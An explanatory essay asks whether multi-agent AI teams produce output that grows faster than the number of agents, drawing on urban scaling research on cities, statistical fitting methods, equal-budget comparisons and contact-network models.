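# Does the output of multi-agent AI systems grow faster than the number of agents?

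## What superlinear scaling means and how to test for it

Larger cities tend to have higher wages and more patents per resident than smaller ones. AI programs now work together in groups large enough to compare with cities. A larger group might also produce more per member, or each new member might add less than the one before.

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and a task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop formally. The model reads the history of its actions and observations, picks an action such as a web search, and adds the result to the history. By this definition, an agent that checks its own answer is still one agent, because all the reasoning happens in a single loop. A multi-agent system consists of several agents that exchange messages or share files while they work, and a swarm is a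 multi-agent system with dozens to thousands of members.

Some of these groups are already large. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check step by step. OpenAI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, with a group that had around 10,000 agents at once, according to *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026).

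Language models read and write text in tokens, units roughly the size of a short word. Companies charge by the token, and researchers use token counts to measure how much computing a task takes.

### The power law

Researchers who study cities relate size to output with a power law:

Y = Y₀N^β

Here N is the number of people or agents, Y is what they produce together, and Y₀ is a constant equal to the output of a group of one. As the group grows, output per member stays level if the scaling exponent, β, equals 1 (linear scaling), rises if β is above 1 (superlinear), and falls if β is below 1 (sublinear). For wages and GDP in cities, β is typically near 1.15 in the studies reviewed in *Urban Scaling Laws* (Ribeiro and Netto, 2024).

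Doubling the group multiplies output by 2^β. At β = 1.15 that is 2.22, so output per head rises by about 11%. People often quote 15% instead because they read the exponent as if it applied to changes of any size. Differentiating the power law gives dY/Y = β dN/N, so a city with 1% more people should have about 1.15% more output, but Ribeiro and Netto warn that this arithmetic works only for small increments. A 15% gain per head from each doubling would need an exponent of about 1.20.

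| β | Output when N doubles | Per member | Output when N grows 100-fold | Per member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | × 1.80 | × 0.90 | × 50 | × 0.50 |
| 1.00 | × 2.00 | × 1.00 | × 100 | × 1.00 |
| 1.15 | × 2.22 | × 1.11 | × 200 | × 2.00 |

The difference between linear and superlinear growth is therefore small enough to be hidden by noise between runs over a narrow range of sizes, but it doubles each member's output over a hundredfold range.

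Taking logarithms of the power law gives a straight line, log Y = log Y₀ + β log N, so β is the slope of a plot of output against size on logarithmic axes. The usual estimate of β, which Marquis and Barthelemy (2026) set out in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, is the covariance of log size and log output divided by the variance of log size. They add that this fit returns a value of β even when the quantity follows no power law.

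A straight line passes exactly through any two points, so two data points cannot show whether the relation is straight, curved or accidental. Suppose one agent finds 10 bugs and two agents find 23. The log-log slope is 1.20, which looks superlinear. If the two agents had found 19 instead, a difference that luck could easily produce, the slope would be 0.93. Separating these cases requires repeated runs at several sizes, and the sizes must span a wide range to show whether growth that starts steeply flattens out later.

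Comparisons between groups of different sizes can also mislead when the groups differ in other ways. Marquis and Barthelemy found that built-up area grew with an exponent of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 across 19 cities, yet each city's own area had grown about in proportion to its population. Differences in density and history between the cities had lowered the exponent. Comparisons of agent teams can have the same problem. Before the team of 1,000 that Martin describes, Anthropic had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem with dozens of agents on an earlier model. Both the model and the team size changed, so we can't tell from these two runs what the extra agents contributed.

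### What to count as output

Zarov and colleagues fitted the urban equation to agent teams, measuring how various quantities grew with the number of specialists in a team. They had trained a model to work as a small organisation, in which a "CEO" agent hires up to eight specialists. Lines of code grew with an exponent of 0.41, the number of distinct pairs exchanging direct messages with an exponent of 1.02, and readings of the shared archive with an exponent of 1.13, which is close to the urban figure for wages. The same teams were therefore sublinear, linear or superlinear depending on the quantity measured. Archive readings measure activity rather than output. Even lines of code are only a proxy for output, as Zarov and colleagues acknowledge, since more code need not mean a better program.

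The exponent also depends on the task. Code grew with an exponent of 0.66 in open-ended environments, where many strategies can work, and 0.31 in tasks with a single answer or a fixed specification. A team that must reproduce a given library, for example, runs out of useful code to write.

Many tests of agents report accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, which cannot exceed 100%. If one agent scores 40%, growth at β = 1.15 would put two agents at 89% and three at an impossible 141%. Starting from 1%, the same growth would reach 100% at about 55 agents. A curve of accuracy against team size must therefore flatten eventually, so flattening is only weak evidence against superlinear growth in some other quantity. Accuracy also cannot support a claim of superlinear growth over a wide range of team sizes.

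Counts of bugs found or theorems proved have no such ceiling, at least until the supply runs out. But someone has to check that each item is valid, new and of comparable importance, because ten reports of the same bug should count once and a hundred trivial lemmas may be worth less than one good theorem.

Speed is another separate measure. A team may reach the same result as one agent in a third of the time, which can matter a great deal to the person waiting but doesn't increase output. The difficulty of the hardest problem solved is also a separate measure. The Navier–Stokes group produced one proof, which counts as one result however many agents took part, even though it may be the most important thing any group of agents has done. The proof shows what a very large group can achieve, but we can't estimate a scaling exponent from it because, as Zarov and colleagues note, no one tried the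 problem with a single agent.

### What to count as input

N in the power law is the number of members. This is a natural measure for cities, because each resident takes roughly the same resources to support. Agents have no fixed size, since one can run for a minute or a week and use a thousand tokens or a billion.

Counting agents can therefore overstate how well a team scales. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports experiments in which token use grew with the square of the number of agents, N. If output in such a system grew as N^1.15, it would be superlinear in agents. The exponent for tokens would be only 1.15 divided by 2, or about 0.58, so doubling the tokens would yield only about 1.5 times the output. Both exponents would be correct, but a buyer who pays for tokens should care about the lower one.

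Cost is not exactly proportional to token count either, because reading and writing are priced differently. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives a price of $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those rates, a 1,000-token message costs 4 cents to write. If 99 other agents each read it, the reading costs 79 cents in total, about twenty times as much. Users can also pay to save time, since the same model has a fast mode that generates tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly for double the price.

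The measured exponent also depends on which agents are counted. Zarov and colleagues counted the specialists but not the CEO. They point out that if output were exactly proportional to the size of the whole organisation, including the CEO, a fit against one to eight specialists would give an exponent of about 0.73. This choice alone may explain some of the sublinearity in their code figures.

### Comparing teams on an equal budget

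Adding agents usually adds computing, and more computing usually helps a single agent too. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) describes a choice between scaling out, by adding agents, and scaling up, by giving one agent more computing. An equal-budget comparison measures whether a team or a single agent does better with the same number of tokens or the same amount of money.

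Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, ran this comparison on questions that require chaining several facts together. They gave a single agent and five kinds of team equal budgets of thinking tokens, which cover intermediate reasoning but exclude the prompt and the final answer. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, and the best team, two debaters and a third agent that settled the answer, answered 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debate team scored 37.0% and the single agent 29.0%, but the models hardly reasoned at that budget. At every larger budget, the single agent scored highest or was statistically tied with the best team.

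Their explanation rests on a theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality. Let C be everything the single agent can see, M the messages that team members pass on, and Y the correct answer. The messages derive from C, so they can hold no more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An ideal reader of the full material can therefore always do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models, however, lose track of facts in long or noisy texts, and Tran and Kiela accept that a team that filters the material well may then match or beat a single agent. The inequality also applies only if the team has no information beyond what the single agent already has. This condition fails when ten agents search ten different websites and bring back evidence that was never in C.

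Results from longer tasks point to a similar accounting problem. The eight-specialist organisation of Zarov and colleagues scored 39.0% on a set of olympiad-level proofs, compared with 23.8% for a single agent. Across 12 benchmarks, however, the single agent achieved about four fifths of the organisation's average gain when it was allowed to think longer, using up to as many output tokens as the organisation. Eight agents that worked alone, with a selector to choose among their answers, also reached similar scores. The organisation mainly saved time, taking about a third as long as the single agent by the paper's derived measure of latency.

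A claim about superlinear growth needs both a scaling exponent and an equal-budget comparison, because they measure different things. A team design that wastes most of its tokens at small sizes could improve steeply as it grows, with β above 1, and still produce less than a single agent with the same token budget at every size tested.

### The argument from possible pairs

Much of the intuition that large groups should be disproportionately productive comes from a count. A group of N members contains

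N(N−1)/2

possible pairs. Ten agents form 45 pairs, 20 form 190, 100 form 4,950 and 10,000 form about 50 million. Doubling a large group roughly quadruples the pairs. If every pair had the same small chance of combining two ideas into something useful, output would grow almost as N², and even a modest contribution of this kind on top of individual work would lift β above 1.

But the formula counts pairs that could exchange information. How many do so depends on the communication structure, the pattern of who can exchange information with whom. A group of 100 agents has 4,950 links if every agent can communicate with every other, but only 99 if 99 workers report to one coordinator. The number of direct-message pairs that Zarov and colleagues observed grew about in proportion to team size, with the exponent of 1.02 given above, and not to its square.

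Even when two agents do communicate, the exchange uses tokens and may add no new information. In *Scaling Behavior*, the study with quadratic token use, accuracy rose with the first additional agents, peaked and then fell. In abstract algebra and formal logic it fell from the start, by about 27% between one agent and eight for Llama-3.1-70B. Agents that share a model also tend to share mistakes, so a team may supply only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent agents. That smaller number is the team's effective size, and *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes a scaling law for it. The number of pairs is a reason to look for output that grows superlinearly with the number of agents, but it can't replace measuring that output.

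### A test for superlinear scaling

A comparison between groups of agents can misleadingly suggest superlinear scaling if the groups have different instructions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of finding vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. A swarm of 45 agents with a shared forum found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently found 21 using 6.5 million. On log-log axes, a line through those two points has a slope of about 1.8, where 1 would be linear. However, the independent agents were told to search only certain core directories, and roughly half of the vulnerabilities the swarm found were outside them. Within the core directories, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in tokens per vulnerability. The swarm also found new vulnerabilities at a roughly constant rate throughout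 its run, so its output grew about linearly with tokens.

A sound test varies N while holding the model, the task and the search space fixed. The experimenter runs the same task several times at each team size, for example with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 100 agents or more, and includes any coordinator in N. The task has to be large enough that the biggest team does not exhaust it. For every run, the experimenter counts valid, distinct results and logs the tokens, money and hours used. If each agent receives the same allowance at every team size, the slope of log output against log N estimates β, and growth counts as superlinear only if the whole margin of error lies above 1. Plotting output against total resources used shows whether the extra agents produced enough to justify the resources they added. Running a single agent with the largest team's entire budget provides the equal-budget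 comparison.

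## How patents, wages and output grow with city size

Most of the evidence that larger cities produce more per head comes from comparing existing cities, because researchers can't change one city's size while holding everything else fixed. The comparison in *Growth, innovation, scaling, and the pace of life in cities* (Bettencourt, Lobo and colleagues, 2007) prompted much of the later work.

### The 2007 study

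Bettencourt and colleagues gathered data mainly from the United States, with some from China, Germany and the European Union as a whole. They tried to treat each city as one labour market, with an urban core and the surrounding districts that send many commuters into it. They used official metropolitan areas for the US and urban administrative units for China. They estimated β for each quantity with the usual log-log fit.

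| Quantity | Place and year | Cities | β | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New patents | US, 2001 | 331 | 1.27 | 1.25–1.29 |
| Inventors | US, 2001 | 331 | 1.25 | 1.22–1.27 |
| Total wages | US, 2002 | 361 | 1.12 | 1.09–1.13 |
| GDP | EU, 1999–2003 | 196 | 1.26 | 1.09–1.46 |
| GDP | China, 2002 | 295 | 1.15 | 1.06–1.23 |
| GDP | Germany, 2003 | 37 | 1.13 | 1.03–1.23 |
| Serious crimes | US, 2003 | 287 | 1.16 | 1.11–1.18 |
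| Total employment | US, 2001 | 331 | 1.01 | 0.99–1.02 |
| Household water use | China, 2002 | 295 | 1.01 | 0.89–1.11 |
| Length of electrical cables | Germany, 2002 | 380 | 0.87 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Petrol stations | US, 2001 | 318 | 0.77 | 0.74–0.81 |

At these exponents, a US metropolitan area with ten times the population of another has on average 86% more patents, 32% more wages and 41% fewer petrol stations per resident.

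Bettencourt and colleagues divided the results into three groups. Social quantities such as wealth, invention, crime and new AIDS cases had exponents of about 1.1 to 1.3. Individual needs such as jobs, housing and household water grew in proportion to population, and infrastructure grew with an exponent of about 0.8. They attributed the first group's faster-than-proportional growth to social interaction, and later network models tried to express that explanation in equations.

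The grouping holds on average. Ribeiro and Netto's typical value of 1.15 for wages and GDP comes from a collection of more than 550 exponents from 70 papers, in which exponents for individual needs cluster around 1 and those for infrastructure around 0.85. But individual estimates vary widely, from about 0.97 in Britain to 1.34 in western Germany for income or GDP alone. An exponent of 0.97 would mean that people in large cities are slightly poorer than people in small ones.

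### Exceptions in Britain and Germany

The best-studied exception is England and Wales. *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (Arcaute, Hatna and colleagues, 2013) found that total household income there grew roughly in proportion to population. *Superlinear scaling in the urban system of England of Wales* (Hatna, 2017) confirmed this. It also applied the same method to the US, where income grew with an exponent of 1.04, which shows that the method can detect superlinear growth.

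One possible explanation is that location matters more than size in England and Wales. Places near London tend to be rich whatever their size, while places near Liverpool tend to be poorer. Hatna measured how similar average incomes are in cities within 100 km of each other, on an index where 0 means no similarity. The index was 0.79 in England and Wales and 0.61 in the US. If people in Reading or Guildford share in London's economy, treating their towns as separate small cities will understate the benefit of size.

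Germany is a different kind of exception. Altmann (2024), in *Statistical Laws in Complex Systems*, found that the GDP of German administrative units fits a linear law. van Raan (2021), in *German Cities with Universities*, offers a possible explanation. Among cities that form their own administrative district, exponents were as high as 1.34 within single regions but only 1.03 for the country as a whole. Southern cities produce far more than eastern cities of the same size. When regions have different baselines, a line fitted to all the cities can be flatter than the lines fitted within most regions.

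Administrative boundaries can also distort individual data points. Wolfsburg has about 125,000 inhabitants, and Volkswagen employs 70,000 people there. Many of those workers presumably live outside the city, so they add to its output but not to its population. A small city with such a large output lowers the fitted exponent.

Bettencourt and Lobo (2015), in *Urban Scaling in Europe*, responded to such results by arguing that urban scaling theory applies only to functional cities, which are integrated labour markets, and makes no prediction for administrative units. Using newly harmonised metropolitan areas with more than 500,000 people, they obtained GDP exponents of 1.17 for Germany, 1.20 for France, 1.13 for Spain, 1.12 for the UK and 1.08 for Italy. The samples were small, with only 8 cities in Spain and 11 in Italy, and the intervals for both countries included 1.

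To get a larger sample, they pooled 102 cities from 12 countries. They first subtracted each country's average log population and average log GDP, so that differences in national wealth would not affect the exponent. The pooled exponent was 1.17, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.22. The simplest version of their theory predicts 7/6, or about 1.17.

The reply is a good answer to the German result, since Germany looks superlinear when the units are metropolitan areas. It is weaker for England and Wales, because Arcaute and colleagues had also built metropolitan areas from commuting data and income remained linear. The two sides also used different measures. GDP counts what people produce in a city, while household income counts what its residents receive. The interval for the UK's 15 metropolitan areas, 1.00 to 1.25, has linear growth as its lower bound. The reply also weakens part of the original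 case, since the Chinese figures from 2007 came from administrative units.

### How boundaries and minimum size change the exponent

Arcaute and colleagues tested the effect of city boundaries by drawing them in more than 20,000 ways. They started with 8,850 wards, the small areas that elect local councillors, and joined neighbouring wards whose population density exceeded a threshold. They then added an outlying ward to one of these cities if a large enough share of the ward's workers commuted there. By varying the density threshold, the commuting threshold and the minimum size of a city, they produced everything from small dense cores to regions that covered almost the whole country.

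Income grew about linearly with city size throughout, but the result for patents depended on which cities were included. Patents grew faster than linearly when the sample included every city with more than 10,000 people, but linear growth fitted acceptably when it included only cities above 50,000. Some cities with more than 180,000 people had no recorded patents in ten years, while some places with fewer than 2,000 had at least one. The most inventive places for their size were university and technology towns such as Cambridge, not the largest cities.

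In the US, the choice of city boundaries changes the size of the effect but usually not its direction. Hatna's income exponent was 1.04 for cities defined by density alone and 1.08 for the official statistical areas. These exponents imply that a city with ten times the population has about 10% and 20% higher income per head, respectively. Leaving out places with fewer than 30,000 people raised the density-based exponent from 1.04 to 1.06. Superlinear growth disappeared only when the density threshold was so high that cities broke up into separate cores.

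According to *Intra-settlement scaling across the urban–rural continuum*, extending a city's boundary into its thinly populated fringe also changes infrastructure exponents, often moving sublinear ones towards 1.

Defenders of urban scaling accept that exponents depend on how city boundaries are drawn. *Hyperscaling of spatial fluctuations constrains the development of urban populations* (2026) reviews evidence that they also differ between continents, and concludes that this does not invalidate the theory. That seems right, since a theory of labour markets need not apply to arbitrary patches of land. But the variation is a reason not to quote 1.15 as a universal exponent.

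### How the statistical model changes the exponent

Even with fixed boundaries, the exponent depends on how the analyst treats the scatter around the line. *Is this scaling nonlinear?* (Leitão, Miotto and colleagues, 2016) fitted five statistical models to each of 15 datasets. In all five models, average output follows a power law, and the models differ only in how individual cities deviate from that average.

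The usual least-squares fit gives every city the same weight. In Brazil, half the population lives in the 201 largest of 5,565 municipalities, while the smaller half of the municipalities holds only 8.2% of the population, so small places dominate the fit. Leitão and colleagues compared this fit with a model that gives equal weight to people. The model assigns each unit of output, such as one patent, to a random person. A person's chance of receiving it is proportional to N^(β−1), where N is the population of their city. For AIDS deaths in Brazil, one of the city-based models gave an exponent β of 0.61, and the person-based model gave 1.04.

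Changing the assumptions about scatter can remove an apparent effect. Least squares gave an exponent of 1.46 for cinema attendance in European cities, but when Leitão and colleagues estimated from the data how quickly the scatter grows with city size, the exponent fell to 1.00. In 12 of the 15 datasets, all five models failed a test of whether they could plausibly have generated the data. The usual 95% interval is unreliable in those cases because it assumes that the model is correct. They classified four relationships as linear, four as superlinear, three as sublinear and four as inconclusive.

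Leitão and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not refute superlinear growth, because a better model of the scatter might still give an exponent above 1. Some findings also held in all five models, such as the exponent for US GDP, which stayed between 1.11 and 1.14. Hatna, who used their method alongside least squares, found that least squares alone would generally have led to the same conclusions.

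Barthelemy (2019), in *Tomography of scaling*, tried to avoid the choice of model by comparing cities in pairs. If two cities have populations P₁ and P₂ and outputs Y₁ and Y₂, the exponent that connects them is

β_local = log(Y₂/Y₁) / log(P₂/P₁)

For two cities of similar size, the local exponent is mostly noise because its denominator is close to zero. If a power law holds, the local exponents should settle around a single value as the ratio of the populations grows. For US GDP, they settled near the fitted value of 1.11.

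Barthelemy also answered the objection that superlinear growth is an artefact of fitting totals. Total GDP rises with population under almost any theory, so a close fit to totals is weak evidence about output per head. When Barthelemy fitted GDP per head instead, the exponent was 0.11, just as a total exponent of 1.11 implies. Larger US cities do produce more per head, but population accounts for only 42% of the variation in GDP per head, compared with 98% of the variation in total GDP.

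Patents are much less regular. For each region, Barthelemy picked the reference city whose local exponents varied least and used the average of those exponents to predict patents everywhere else.

| Region | Least-squares β | β from the reference city | Cities predicted within a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1.06 | 0.96 | 62% |
| US | 1.35 | 1.19 | 55% |
| OECD countries | 1.28 | 1.43 | 37% |

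Barthelemy concluded that the number of patents grows linearly or slightly sublinearly with city size in the UK, and superlinearly in the US. Patents across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, may not follow any single power law, perhaps because the sample mixes very different economies. Leitão and colleagues classed the growth of patents with city size as linear in both the UK and the OECD.

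Even the US result can be interpreted another way. Barthelemy found that a straight line with a threshold (patents = 0.0018 × population − 19.4) fitted the 2005 data about as well as a power law with β = 1.35. The power law predicts that a city of 2 million people will produce more than twice as many patents per head as a city of 200,000, while the threshold formula predicts about 5% more. A city may need a minimum size before it produces any patents, and gain little per head after that. The pairwise comparison favoured the power law, though with a wide margin of error.

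Bettencourt and Lobo say that British inventors file most of their patents in the United States, and that counting those filings shows a strong effect of city size in the UK. Their pooled exponent for European patents, which leaves out the UK, was 1.13, with an interval of 0.91 to 1.34. Patents had one of the largest exponents in the 2007 study, but they are weaker evidence for superlinear growth than US wages or GDP.

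### More productive people, or different people?

If large US cities do produce more per head, they might be making their residents more productive, for example by bringing workers together with suitable employers and useful ideas. Or productive people might move to large cities and be no more productive there than before. In that case, an engineer who moves from a small town to a large city raises the city's output and lowers the town's, and the country gains nothing.

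Hatna reports an earlier finding by Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky that larger US metropolitan areas have more patents per resident because a higher proportion of their residents are inventors, not because each inventor is more productive. The 2007 figures are consistent with this. The number of inventors grew with population with an exponent of 1.25 and the number of patents with an exponent of 1.27, so patents per inventor grew with an exponent of 0.02. A metropolitan area ten times as large would have 86% more patents per resident but only 5% more per inventor.

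Large cities may still contribute to invention. A person who would have become a teacher in a small town may become an inventor in a large city because research jobs are available. The larger share of inventors could come from people moving in, the kinds of jobs large cities offer, or both.

Hatna tested how much of the faster-than-linear growth in wages the mix of jobs could explain. The number of US adults with a master's degree grew with an exponent of 1.05 and the number whose education ended at high school with 0.95, so larger cities have more highly educated populations. Hatna then calculated what each city would earn if every worker received the national average pay for their occupation or industry. These hypothetical earnings had an exponent of 1.01 to 1.02, compared with 1.04 for actual income, so differences in the number and type of jobs accounted for between a quarter and a half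 of the excess over linear growth. In England and Wales, both hypothetical and actual incomes grew linearly.

The remainder is an upper limit on what city size itself might contribute, at least within Hatna's comparison. Occupational groups are broad, so the lawyers in a large city may be more skilled than those in a small one. Higher pay may also partly compensate for higher costs, since Bettencourt and colleagues found that housing costs rise with city size roughly in step with wealth.

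Records that follow individual workers can separate these explanations better than census totals. If workers earn more soon after moving to a larger city, skills they already had cannot explain the whole increase. Sorting is the better explanation if their pay hardly changes but they already earned more than their neighbours before they left. This comparison is imperfect because people tend to move when they have a good offer, and some benefits of a large city may build up over years of work there.

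Ribeiro and Netto cite estimates from economics that doubling a city's size by bringing different industries together could raise productivity by 3% to 8%. This would correspond to an exponent between 1.04 and 1.11, which is above 1 but below the 1.12 for US wages. They also mention a less favourable reading, in which superlinear growth reflects the concentration of wealth in a country's largest cities at the expense of the others.

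Bettencourt and Lobo argue that moving people out of London to smaller cities would make the UK poorer. That follows if London makes people more productive, but not if it mainly attracts people who would be productive anywhere. This distinction also matters for agents, because a team made of copies of one model cannot improve by attracting better members.

### What happens when one city grows

A comparison across cities describes different places at one moment. It is tempting to read it as a forecast, so that a city that doubles its population will come to resemble one that is already twice as large. The 2007 study used its exponents in this way. Bettencourt and colleagues assumed that a city spends its resources on maintaining existing residents and adding new ones:

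Y₀N^β = RN + E(dN/dt)

Here R is the amount of resources needed to maintain one person for a unit of time, E is the amount needed to add one person, and dN/dt is the rate of population growth. The population levels off if β is below 1, but if β is above 1 and the city starts above a certain size, growth accelerates until the equation gives an infinite population at a finite date. Resources would run out first, so Bettencourt and colleagues concluded that cities must make major innovations at ever shorter intervals to avoid collapse. This argument works only if β describes how a single city changes over time, which a comparison across cities cannot establish.

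For example, if one town has a good harbour and another does not, the harbour may both make the first town rich and attract people, so the larger town has higher output per head. Adding people to the second town would not give it a harbour, so its output per head might not rise to match. More generally, Marquis and Barthelemy treat the pattern across cities as a snapshot of cities with different histories, each of which may have its own relationship between population and output.

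The opposite mistake is to read β directly from one city's history. Output also changes for reasons that have nothing to do with population, such as national economic growth. If g is the percentage growth in output from all such causes and n is the percentage growth in population, the apparent exponent for small changes is

β_apparent = β + g/n

Suppose a city has a true β of 1.15 in a country where output per head rises by 2% a year for other reasons. If the city's population grows by 1% in a year, its output grows by about 3.15%, so its apparent exponent is about 3.15. If the population grows by only 0.1%, the apparent exponent is about 21.

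In *On the relation between Transversal and Longitudinal Scaling in Cities*, Ribeiro, Meirelles and colleagues (2019) followed 5,507 Brazilian municipalities over time, comparing each one's population with its GDP and the length of its water network. The exponents differed between municipalities, but their average approached the exponent found across cities once the researchers removed external influences and kept only municipalities with enough population growth. They took this as support for the view that individual cities follow the pattern of the whole system on a smaller scale.

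Land use gives less support to that view. *Cross-sectional Urban Scaling Fails in Predicting Temporal Growth of Cities* (2019) followed 275 Chinese cities from 2000 to 2016 and found that built-up area varied with population differently across cities than over time. Marquis and Barthelemy's 19 cities showed a similar mismatch. *Intra-settlement scaling* suggests this happens because cities usually expand at their thinly populated edges, so new residents take up more land than existing ones. Altmann also warns against predicting one city's future from a comparison across many, and cites a study of traffic delays in which comparing cities gave different results from tracking them over time.

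For economic output, the Brazilian study is the best evidence that cities become more productive per head as they grow, but it supports that claim only on average and only for cities that grew fast enough. Cause and effect may be hardest to separate in those cities. A new industry can raise a city's output and draw in workers at the same time, and the exponent measured over that city's history would then be above 1 even if the newcomers made no one more productive.

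## How contact networks could make city output superlinear

Larger cities might make people more productive by giving each resident more people to learn from, hire and trade with. Researchers who model the superlinear growth of wealth and invention nearly all start from this idea, according to Ribeiro and Netto. They disagree about why contacts should multiply as a city grows. Ribeiro and Rybski (2021), in *Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws*, put many of the models in a common form:

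Y = gNk

Here k is the average number of contacts per person and g is the output one contact generates. If g is the same in every city, output per person rises only when k does. An exponent of 1.15 requires k to grow as N^0.15. If everyone met everyone, k would be close to N and the exponent would be 2. A model therefore has to explain both why contacts per person increase with city size and why they increase so slowly.

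### Bettencourt's derivation

Probably the most influential explanation comes from Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*. It starts with geometry. As people move around a city, each of them covers a certain area, and the number of people they meet is that area multiplied by the population density, N/A, where A is the city's land area. Adding up the contacts of all N residents gives

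Y = GN²/A

where G is the output of one contact multiplied by the area that one person covers. If cities of every size occupied the same amount of land, output would grow as N². Larger cities occupy more land, so the next step is to work out how much more.

Bettencourt assumes that even a newcomer must be able to afford to reach any part of the city. The cost of crossing it is proportional to its width, √A, and a newcomer's contacts yield GN/A. Setting the two equal, with ε as the cost per unit of distance, gives

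GN/A = ε√A, so A = (G/ε)^(2/3) N^(2/3)

A city with twice the population covers about 1.6 times as much land and is therefore denser. Putting this area into the first formula gives output that grows as N^(4/3), and this exponent is higher than those measured for wages and GDP.

The estimate is too high because it spreads people evenly over all the land, whereas they meet in streets and other shared spaces. Bettencourt therefore replaces A with Aₙ, the area of the street and infrastructure network. Each new resident adds a stretch of network about as long as the average distance between neighbours, √(A/N), so

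Aₙ ∝ N√(A/N) = √(AN) ∝ N^(5/6)

Y = GN²/Aₙ ∝ N^(2 − 5/6) = N^(7/6)

The predicted exponent is about 1.17. A city with ten times the population should have about 47% more output per head and 32% less network area per head.

For US urban areas in 2006, Bettencourt measured an exponent of 0.849 ± 0.038 for roads, which is consistent with the predicted 5/6. The exponent for GDP was 1.126 ± 0.023, so the prediction of 1.167 lies slightly above the interval. The evidence for the intermediate step is weaker because published exponents for land area range from 0.56 to 1.04, which Bettencourt attributes to inconsistent definitions of a city.

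### What happens when an assumption fails

The derivation needs residents to mix across the whole city. Bettencourt allows for partial mixing by making travel distance proportional to A^(H/2), where H describes how people's paths fill space. The output exponent becomes

β = 1 + H / (2(2 + H))

With H = 1, a person can reach every part of the city and β is 7/6. With H = 0.5, people cover only separate patches and β falls to 1.10. As H approaches 0, β approaches 1, so a city divided into neighbourhoods that don't mix gains nothing from its size. An H of about 0.67 would match the American GDP figure exactly, but being able to adjust H makes the theory harder to refute.

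The scaling exponents also depend on whose yield must cover the travel cost. Bettencourt uses the newcomer's yield, GN/A, rather than the average resident's higher yield, GN/Aₙ. If the average yield had to match the cost instead, the same algebra would have land area grow as N^(1/2) and total output as N^(5/4).

The second assumption is that the network expands more slowly than the population. In general, β equals 2 minus the exponent for network area. If streets expanded in proportion to population, residents of larger cities would be no closer together and output would be linear.

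A model can produce a similar exponent without assuming that people balance a travel budget. Ribeiro and Rybski describe one by Molinero and Thurner, in which people live stacked in buildings while streets lie nearly flat, so larger cities fit more people around each stretch of street. Using the measured geometry of thousands of cities, the model gives an exponent of about 1.14. An observed exponent near 1.15 therefore can't show that travel costs are the cause.

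Bettencourt also assumes that human effort has a limit, so G does not change with city size. If G is kept in the derivation, output is proportional to G^(2/3)N^(7/6). If G fell by about two thirds as population grew a hundredfold, perhaps because people in crowded places avoided strangers, output would grow linearly with population.

Bettencourt found no trend in G with city size across 313 US metropolitan areas. But G was estimated by multiplying GDP per head by road area per head, and this product stays constant whenever the exponents for GDP and roads add up to 2. The test therefore supports the predicted relation between output and roads, but doesn't measure how much effort people put into their contacts.

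The last assumption is that output is proportional to the number of contacts. Burgess (2016), in *On the scaling of functional spaces, from smart cities to cloud computing*, compares this to Metcalfe's law, a disputed rule that a network's value grows with the number of possible links. Burgess also points out that the derivation takes for granted that anyone can reach anyone else at the same average cost and that the infrastructure has enough spare capacity to avoid congestion.

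Another weakness is that the approach gives all social outputs the same exponent, although the measured exponents for wages and patents differ. *Modeling cities* (2019) makes the related criticism that the approach cannot yet explain the large variation among real cities.

### Evidence from phone records

All these contact models predict that people in larger cities have more contacts. In *The scaling of human interactions with city size* (2012), Schläpfer, Bettencourt and colleagues tested this with 440 million call records from a Portuguese mobile operator, covering 15 months and about a fifth of the country's population. They counted two people as contacts only if each had called the other at least once, which removes most call centres and wrong numbers. They then scaled up each city's total to allow for the operator's local market share.

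Across 140 cities, total contacts grew with population with an exponent of 1.12 (interval 1.11 to 1.14). People in a city twice as large therefore had about 9% more contacts each. A typical resident of Lisbon, with about 500,000 people, had nearly twice as many contacts as a resident of Lixa, a town of 4,000. The whole distribution of contacts shifted upwards with city size, so the result was not produced by a few extremely sociable people.

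The exponent again depends on how city boundaries are drawn. It was only 1.05, with an interval of 1.00 to 1.11, for nine larger urban zones, which come closest to the functional cities that Bettencourt and Lobo consider the right test of the theory. Landline records from 24 British cities gave 1.08. Household income in England and Wales grows only about linearly with city population, so more contacts may not always bring more income, although the studies drew boundaries differently.

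Schläpfer and colleagues also measured clustering, the share of a person's contacts who are in contact with each other. It stayed at about 0.25 in Portuguese cities of all sizes. If people in larger cities picked contacts at random from the larger pool, clustering would fall sharply with city size. People in larger cities apparently have more contacts in total but still form groups as tightly knit as those in small towns.

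This matters because tightly knit groups can trap information. The researchers simulated a piece of news passing between callers to check whether the extra contacts still help information spread. In the simulation, people who spent longer on the phone with each other were more likely to pass the news on. The speed at which the news reached 100 people grew with city size, with an exponent of 0.11 to 0.15, though the intervals extended from 0.02 to 0.26.

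Alencar, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise in *Validating Urban Scaling Laws through Mobile Phone Data*, using 3.1 billion records from Brazil and limiting their analysis to its 100 largest cities. They estimated exponents of 1.19 for contacts and 1.25 for trips of more than 2 km, compared with 1.12 for GDP. The average user had about 10 contacts in São Paulo and 7 in Belém, a city about an eighth of its size.

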